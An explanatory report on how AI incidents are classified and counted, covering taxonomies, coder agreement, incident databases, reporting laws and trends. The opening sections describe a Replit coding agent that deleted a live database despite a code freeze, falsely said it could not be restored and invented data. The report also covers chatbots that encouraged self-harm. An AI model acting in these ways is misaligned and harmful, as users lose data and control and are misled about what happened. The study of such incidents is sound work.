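In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. By SaaStr's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

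The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he reported that Replit's rollback function had worked. The agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

Some steps in this chain of events are better supported by the sources than others. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, according to Fortune (2025). The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both testing and live data. Masad also said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents (TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*). This lack of access may explain the false message about recovery.

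The agent's instructions are less certain because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The Stack also doubts that a quickly built trial project should be called "production". Nobody has established why the agent ran the command. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but this is weak evidence because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong.

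Classifiers could also disagree about where the incident ends. On 20 July the agent broke another code freeze, which could count as a second incident or as part of the first. The AI Incident Database has one record for the whole episode and a separate one for a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files.

### One deletion under five schemes

*Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database has labels from only one scheme, the MIT taxonomy, and software assigned them. The other labels in the table are illustrations based on each scheme's definitions.

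| Scheme | Label | Confidence | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET mechanisms | AI failure | High | Test the agent more thoroughly |
| CSET mechanisms | Failure of human oversight | Moderate | Require approval for destructive commands |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Live and test data in one database | Known | Separate the databases |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Misreading of empty query results | Potential | Train and test the agent on such cases |
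| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; after deployment | High, except for "AI" | None in particular |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Level of automation | High | Limit what the agent can do alone |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | System life cycle issues | High | Separate development from live use |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Technology readiness | Moderate | Keep new tools away from live data |
| Six factors | Poor robustness | High | Make the agent more reliable |
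| Six factors | Misleading outputs | High | Check the agent's claims against the documentation |
| Six factors | Loss of human accountability | Low | Give users a freeze that the agent cannot override |

Of the CSET mechanisms, "AI failure" fits best because both Replit and its customer regarded the agent's action as wrong. "Failure of human oversight" fits if it includes supervisors who had no real chance to intervene, as in Hoffmann's driver-assistance cases. Integration harm fits poorly because the agent malfunctioned.

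MIT's labels are the least useful for prevention, since the same three would also fit the home-care errors in Arkansas. The label "AI" is also debatable. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines this field as whoever or whatever a source presents as the main cause. Most headline writers blamed the agent, but people at Replit had decided to use one database, so "human" would also be defensible.

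The ISO risk sources are the closest match to the changes Replit made. Replit's documentation now describes separate development and production databases (Replit). In September 2025, the company also introduced four autonomy levels, from "Low", where the agent only carries out a list of tasks, to "Max", where it plans everything itself (Replit, 2025). Separating the databases does more to prevent this kind of deletion than limiting autonomy, because even an agent on "Low" could delete live data if it had access to them.

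Of the six factors, lost accountability is assigned with low confidence. Lemkin had no way to enforce the freeze, but Masad answered for the deletion by publicly calling it unacceptable and announcing changes within days. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites the case as an example of "insufficient control", which describes Lemkin's position more precisely. Use outside the intended context is also a weak candidate because Replit advertised its product to people with no coding skills and called it "the safest place for vibe coding".

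### Multiple causes and shares of blame

The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system, and the same test works for a single factor. If the test and live data had been in separate databases, the agent could have deleted only test data. If it had obeyed the freeze, it would have deleted nothing. Both factors were therefore necessary for the loss of live data.

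The false message about recovery fails this test for the deletion but passes it for the delay in restoring the data, so a classifier has to specify which harm the test is about. Each remedy needs the same check. SaaStr accepts that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that Replit's planned chat-only mode would enforce a code freeze.

The test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes alone would have been enough. Suppose the invented lender's model misreads an applicant's income and also uses an outdated address, and either error alone would lead to a refusal. If only one is corrected, the applicant is still refused, so under the test neither error counts as a cause. The classifier also has to ask what would have happened without both errors.

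Percentage shares of blame are rarely justified for causes that work together. In the Replit case, removing either the shared database or the agent's disobedience would have prevented the whole loss, so each factor could be assigned 100% of it, for a total of 200%. Giving each factor half makes the shares depend on how the classifier divides the causes. If the classifier split the first factor into "one database" and "permission to delete from it", there would be three necessary factors with a third each, and Replit's set-up would have two-thirds of the blame instead of half, even though the facts were the same.

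Percentages make sense when each cause produces separate harms. If 70 of a lender's 100 wrong refusals came only from misread incomes and 30 only from old addresses, a 70/30 split would show the share of refusals each cause produced. Courts also sometimes divide fault by percentage, but they are deciding who should pay, which is partly a moral judgement.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

Two people who classify the same incidents will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

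kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved a failure of human oversight, and each answers "yes" for half of them. If they answered at random, they would both say "yes" 25% of the time and both say "no" 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80 incidents:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

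The coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. This doesn't mean 60% of their labels are correct, since both coders could make the same mistake.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is very common. Of 988 incidents with MIT's timing label, 958 were "post-deployment". Two coders who assigned the three timing labels randomly at these rates would agree about 94% of the time, so coders who agreed on 97% of incidents would have a kappa of only about 0.5.

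### Published agreement figures

The table gives agreement figures from three incident studies. Each figure covers only the judgement described in its row.

| Study | What the coders judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Whether to include a candidate incident, and if not, why | 50 candidates | 0.85 |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Whether each of 12 failure modes applied | 139 incidents | 0.74 to 0.93 |
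| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Low or high autonomy | 139 incidents | 0.95 |
| Jiao and colleagues | The one failure mode most directly involved | 150 incidents | 0.67 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | All labels, a language model against a person | 100 incidents | 0.92 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk, two language models | 10% of incidents | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Deployers, two language models | 10% of incidents | 0.66 to 0.84 |

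The 0.85 in the first row means that two researchers largely agreed on which events belonged in the study. It doesn't measure whether they agreed on the failure mode in each event.

Agreement on the failure modes was also fairly high. It was lowest for "accumulated behavioral drift", where a coder has to judge how far an agent has moved from its intended role, and highest for "unclear agent role". But the two coders had helped write the definitions and revised them over more than sixteen rounds, so people who had only read the definitions would probably agree less. After the test, the coders divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most of the published labels each reflect a single coder's judgement.

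The lower figure from Jiao and colleagues may partly reflect their rule that each incident gets only one failure mode. Two coders could agree that poor robustness and weak oversight both contributed to the Replit deletion but choose different ones as the label, and the study would count that as a disagreement. Allowing several labels avoids this problem. The two studies also differ in their categories and incidents, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

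Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between classifiers as a sign that an incident's causes are unclear, and keep it in the record. Training doesn't remove disagreement. Annotators using CSET's harm taxonomy worked with repeatedly revised definitions and examples, but Paeth and colleagues report that the annotators still disagreed, partly because of their cultural and personal experiences.

### Language models as classifiers

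Language models can label thousands of incidents that people don't have time to read. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code all 9,001 incidents in their collection, with a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label. The model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, which is higher than most of the figures in the table for agreement between two people.

That result covers the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and which organisations provided or deployed the system. It doesn't cover technical causes. News reports describe these less fully, so a model might have to guess why an agent deleted a database even if it reads the report just as accurately.

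Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person. The second coder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, came from the same developer as the first, and related models may share errors. The two models still agreed less reliably on deployers than on the type of risk. Identifying a deployer requires knowing who put the system into service, which an incident report may not make clear.

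A model can also choose a reasonable label for a wrong reason. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) cites "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The entry is dated 19 July, the day Lemkin announced the recovery, so the model may have used earlier articles. "Incident" is still a defensible label because the deletion disrupted Lemkin's work. A kappa based only on labels would not detect the error, but the error would matter to anyone using the entry to study how often people can undo such harm. Checking the explanations and rerunning the model when new reports appear would catch more of these mistakes.

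### Can categories be exclusive without becoming vague?

Categories are mutually exclusive if each incident fits only one, and exhaustive if every incident fits at least one. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a classification can be both without becoming too coarse to be useful. Adding an "other" category makes any list exhaustive, but exclusivity is harder because real incidents have several causes. Even a list with only "technical" and "human" causes would put the Replit case in both.

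Coarse categories can also change a study's result. Allmendinger and colleagues checked companies' financial filings to see whether they disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. With MIT's 24 subdomains, 50% of the incidents involved a type that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The share fell to 42% with the seven broader domains, and to 26% when disclosing any AI harm counted.

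Several short questions, much like the fields in Kumar and colleagues' registry, would work better than one long list of causes. For the Replit incident, these could include whether the agent had permission to delete live data, whether a person had to approve the deletion, and whether anyone could undo it. Each question can have mutually exclusive answers, including "unknown", even though the causes overlap. However, many answers would be "unknown", because public records rarely include such details.

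Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of technologies written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list would fix this but make old and new incidents harder to compare, unless someone relabelled the old ones.

### One scheme or several?

The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues largely support this approach, arguing that a database can use several classifications side by side. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident do cause problems, because a definition can determine what a company must report by law.

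The Replit case supports the argument, since an engineer and a researcher studying harm to customers need different labels for it. Some schemes also don't apply to every incident. For example, Goals, Methods and Failures is little use for classifying a deepfake made with a working image generator.

The drawback is incomplete coverage. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database, it held more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had labels from Goals, Methods and Failures. A researcher who wanted to link technical causes to types of harm could have used at most 188 incidents, and fewer if any of those lacked CSET labels.

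Applying one simple scheme to every incident and adding specialised schemes where the evidence allows would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Language models make it practical to label every incident with the simple scheme, and the automatic MIT labels already do some of this. The specialised schemes would still need people who can investigate causes, and every scheme would have to use the same event boundaries. Otherwise, the broken freeze of 20 July might be part of the Replit deletion under one scheme and a separate event under another.

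## What do incident counts show about which factors matter most?

The main counts of labeled incidents all draw on the AI Incident Database, but they differ on what goes wrong most often. In Hoffmann's random sample, AI failures were the most common by a wide margin. Li and colleagues, who studied only generative AI, mostly found failures in how people used it. Malicious actors are the most common factor in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to label the database's incidents. They are also the most common in a smaller set of MIT labels on the AI Incident Database's website.

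| Count | Incidents | Labels per incident | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200, chosen at random | Several | AI failures: 89 (45%) |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Several | Use-related failures: 301 (60%) |
| MIT labels on the database's website | 988 | One | Malicious actors: 283 (29%) |
| MIT tracker, earlier version | About 1,200 | One | Malicious actors: 35% |

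Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design in 48 of the 200 incidents, but found that most of the 200 were unintentional. Li and colleagues counted 301 use-related incidents, 198 of which involved malicious use.

The earlier version of the MIT tracker attributed 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% for all years. Most of the malicious incidents (329 of 426) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a category that also includes humiliating sexual images. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Malicious actors are still the most common cause, followed by system failures, and the initiative's *Incident Overview* classifies about half of the incidents as intentional.

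### Why the counts disagree

A count limited to generative AI leaves out many systems that fail without anyone misusing them, such as driverless cars and the Arkansas home-care algorithm, but keeps all the deepfakes. In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use was the most common failure for every type of output except text. More than half of their incidents (280) involved images, video, audio or a mixture of types.

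"Use-related" is also broader than Hoffmann's "misuse". Of the 301 use-related incidents, 103 involved no malicious use. Some of these concern students who used AI to cheat, which Hoffmann doesn't count as misuse.

MIT's ranking depends on how finely it divides failures. Hoffmann puts malfunctions and biased output into one category, while MIT spreads similar cases over several. Under MIT's labels, the database's website lists 261 incidents of system failure, 219 of discrimination and toxicity, and 109 of misinformation. Together these make 589, more than twice the figure for malicious actors, so an analyst who merged the three groups could report that failures come first. The merged group wouldn't exactly match Hoffmann's category, because people may have produced some of the toxic content on purpose.

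The mix of incidents has also changed. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious actors using AI rose eightfold from 2022.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. This share can fall even when the number of failures stays the same, because other kinds of incidents may increase. For example, if a database records 60 failures and 40 malicious acts in one year, then 60 failures and 80 malicious acts in the next, the share of failures drops from 60% to 43%.

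Relabelling can change the results too. The earlier version of the tracker classed 35% of its roughly 1,200 incidents (about 425) as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The current version classes 26% of 1,600 (about 415) as high-risk. The tracker gained almost 400 incidents between versions, so some of the older ones have probably moved to another category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that several language models did worse than chance on this classification in a small test, and that the initiative planned to relabel everything with a new model and revised instructions.

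### Which harms get into the records

Some victims are much more likely than others to know that AI harmed them. Somebody who finds a fake nude of herself, or loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice, knows that something happened. A job applicant rejected by a biased filter may never learn that the filter existed. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, according to Booth, but that could be because systems were fairer, journalists were less interested or harm went unnoticed. Lost accountability isn't a main category in any of these counts, so its absence from the top of the rankings isn't evidence that it matters less.

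Journalists then choose which of the known cases to cover. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too few cases of integration harm compared with misuse, because misuse of generative AI has driven so much public debate. Li and colleagues add that companies have little reason to publish faults they find during development, and that employees who use AI without permission tend to hide it. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

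Incident counts also depend on the language of the sources. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. One editor's decision to look elsewhere can noticeably change the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local coverage. Of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026, 25 concerned political influence, and 14 of those came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of where harm happens most.

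Slow harms may never produce an event to report. Hoffmann's examples include the energy AI uses and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Li and colleagues coded just two environmental harms and one case of job loss. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm has never had more than three incidents in a year.

The choice of database explains part of this. Allmendinger and colleagues used the same MIT categories but added AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Among incidents involving companies listed in the United States, they found at least 158 since 2016 in three of that domain's categories: concentration of power, employment, and the devaluation of human work. At three a year, the MIT tracker would have recorded about 30 over that period. The OECD's monitor, for example, counts an announcement that outsourcing and more use of AI would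 eliminate about 850 jobs at the airline Qantas. If Qantas had cut those jobs by not replacing people who left, there might have been no announcement for the monitor to count.

Entries also vary widely in how many events and people they cover. The database has one entry for all the Waymo cars reported to have entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, but separate entries for two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago. Counting entries gives the same weight to the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake as to one Florida family whom scammers targeted with fake pictures of their missing dog, because each case has a single entry.

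### Reporting duties in the EU and California

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps, because it wouldn't depend on a journalist noticing the harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, violations of fundamental rights, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to health, property or the environment, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of the draft guidance.

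The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave the starting date as August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since complicated that date. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) and postpones the main rules on high-risk systems, which are in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to the law firm VdA, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

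Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date seems unchanged. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the amended Act, the AI Office will also receive some reports about AI systems, not just models. It now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

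California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is narrower than the EU's rules. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it applies only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

Most of the incidents in the public databases would fall outside both laws. Neither law requires students who make fake nudes of their classmates to report it, and the company behind the tool may be impossible to identify. Booth found that the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. When a scam video spreads on Facebook, reports name Meta but often not the maker of the software that produced it.

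Neither law requires companies to publish their incident reports. In the EU, the reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or release them. So a regulator could learn a good deal from the new reporting duties while researchers continue to rely on news coverage.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even a complete record would not show whether a system had become more dangerous, because the number of incidents also depends on how much people use it. Three quantities determine how many incidents a database records:

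recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system a million times in one year and it causes 100 incidents. The next year they use it three million times and it causes 200. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 100 per million uses to about 67. Somebody deciding whether to use the system has reason to feel reassured by the lower rate, even though a hospital that treats people injured by the system now has twice as many of them to treat.

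Now suppose the database recorded 10% of incidents in the first year and 20% in the second, because journalists had become more interested. Recorded incidents would rise fourfold, from 10 to 40, even though each use had become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating harm from exposure. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and what period to cover. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

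The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as official crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no answer.

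### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case is the number of conversations in which someone in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

Both records from 2024 describe individual suicides. Of the twelve from 2025, only six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three report safety tests in which researchers drew out harmful answers, and three combine many cases or warnings. Software estimated that the twelve records contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost entirely because of two of the combined records. The growth from 2024 to 2025 therefore depends heavily on what one counts.

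| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor: matching records | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| OECD monitor: harms in individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
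| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The counts of two and twelve don't give a rate, because a rate also needs the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred. The counts also miss conversations that should be included. They should cover every conversation in which the chatbot responded badly, but a conversation usually reaches the news only after somebody dies, is injured or sues.

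Mengesha and colleagues estimated the last two rows of the table in three steps:

1. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, took the share in the United States (about 18%), and scaled it up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to every chatbot in both years.
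3. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

On these figures, the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million, but exposure tripled, so the method classifies the trend as "mitigating". After allowing for rough estimates of the errors in the inputs, it gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, which is fairly weak support for the conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation.

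The support is weaker still because much of it comes from one company. The 0.15% is a single measurement applied to two years, so the estimate of exposure grows only because the number of users does. The estimate can't show whether people in distress became more or less likely to turn to a chatbot. The evidence for improved safety comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. OpenAI also ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. This matters less for the trend if the overestimate is about the same in both years.

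Comparing whole years also hides when the change happened. The assumed failure rate stayed at 60% for 19 months and then fell to 8% within three months. By December 2025 there were about seven times as many users as in January 2024, but the failure rate was less than a seventh as high, so that month would have had slightly fewer harmful conversations. The total for 2025 was still two-thirds higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period.

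The method works worst for deliberate harm, because attackers don't report how often they try and failed attempts rarely become public. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only with a rough measure of exposure that doesn't show how many people fraudsters targeted. So nobody can yet say whether harm from malicious actors, the largest category in MIT's counts, is growing faster than exposure.

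### What experts expect

Incident counts cover harms that have already happened and become public. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 experts in late 2025 how severe they expected 24 risks to be over the next five years. This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons, and can revise their answers.

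If organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (such as companies racing to release unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. False information is common in the incident records, but they contain few cyberattacks, at least up to 2025, and hardly any cases of competitive dynamics. Fraud, which dominates MIT's malicious category, was not in the experts' top five.

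The two rankings can both be right, because a risk that has caused few incidents so far can have a high expected severity if it could do enormous damage. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, and put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. An incident count would be a poor guide to such risks, because they would rank low until the catastrophe happened.

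But the experts could be wrong, and few past cases exist to check them against. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs that nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. The definition of "catastrophic" is also so broad that two experts could give the same percentage while imagining very different events. It includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which single hurricanes have caused.

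### What companies disclose

Allmendinger and colleagues measured whether a company's investor filings mention the type of risk behind an incident. Half of the 1,901 incidents in their comparison involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to independent news media.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the first type of risk in its filings but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money. Unlike a person injured by a product, the public usually can't sue when it loses some of its independent news.

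These percentages don't measure how often each harm occurs. They exclude most incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 in the full collection involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. One excluded company is OpenAI, which has more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Companies can also mention a risk in a filing in general terms without describing what happened. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

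The share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may now recognise more risks, or their lawyers may list more of them in disclosures, but neither would show that their systems became safer.

Companies' wider public documents differ from the experts' ranking in much the same way as the incident counts do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared documents from 200 of the world's largest companies with the Delphi results. Almost none of the companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, concentration of power or dangerous capabilities. Even among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones.
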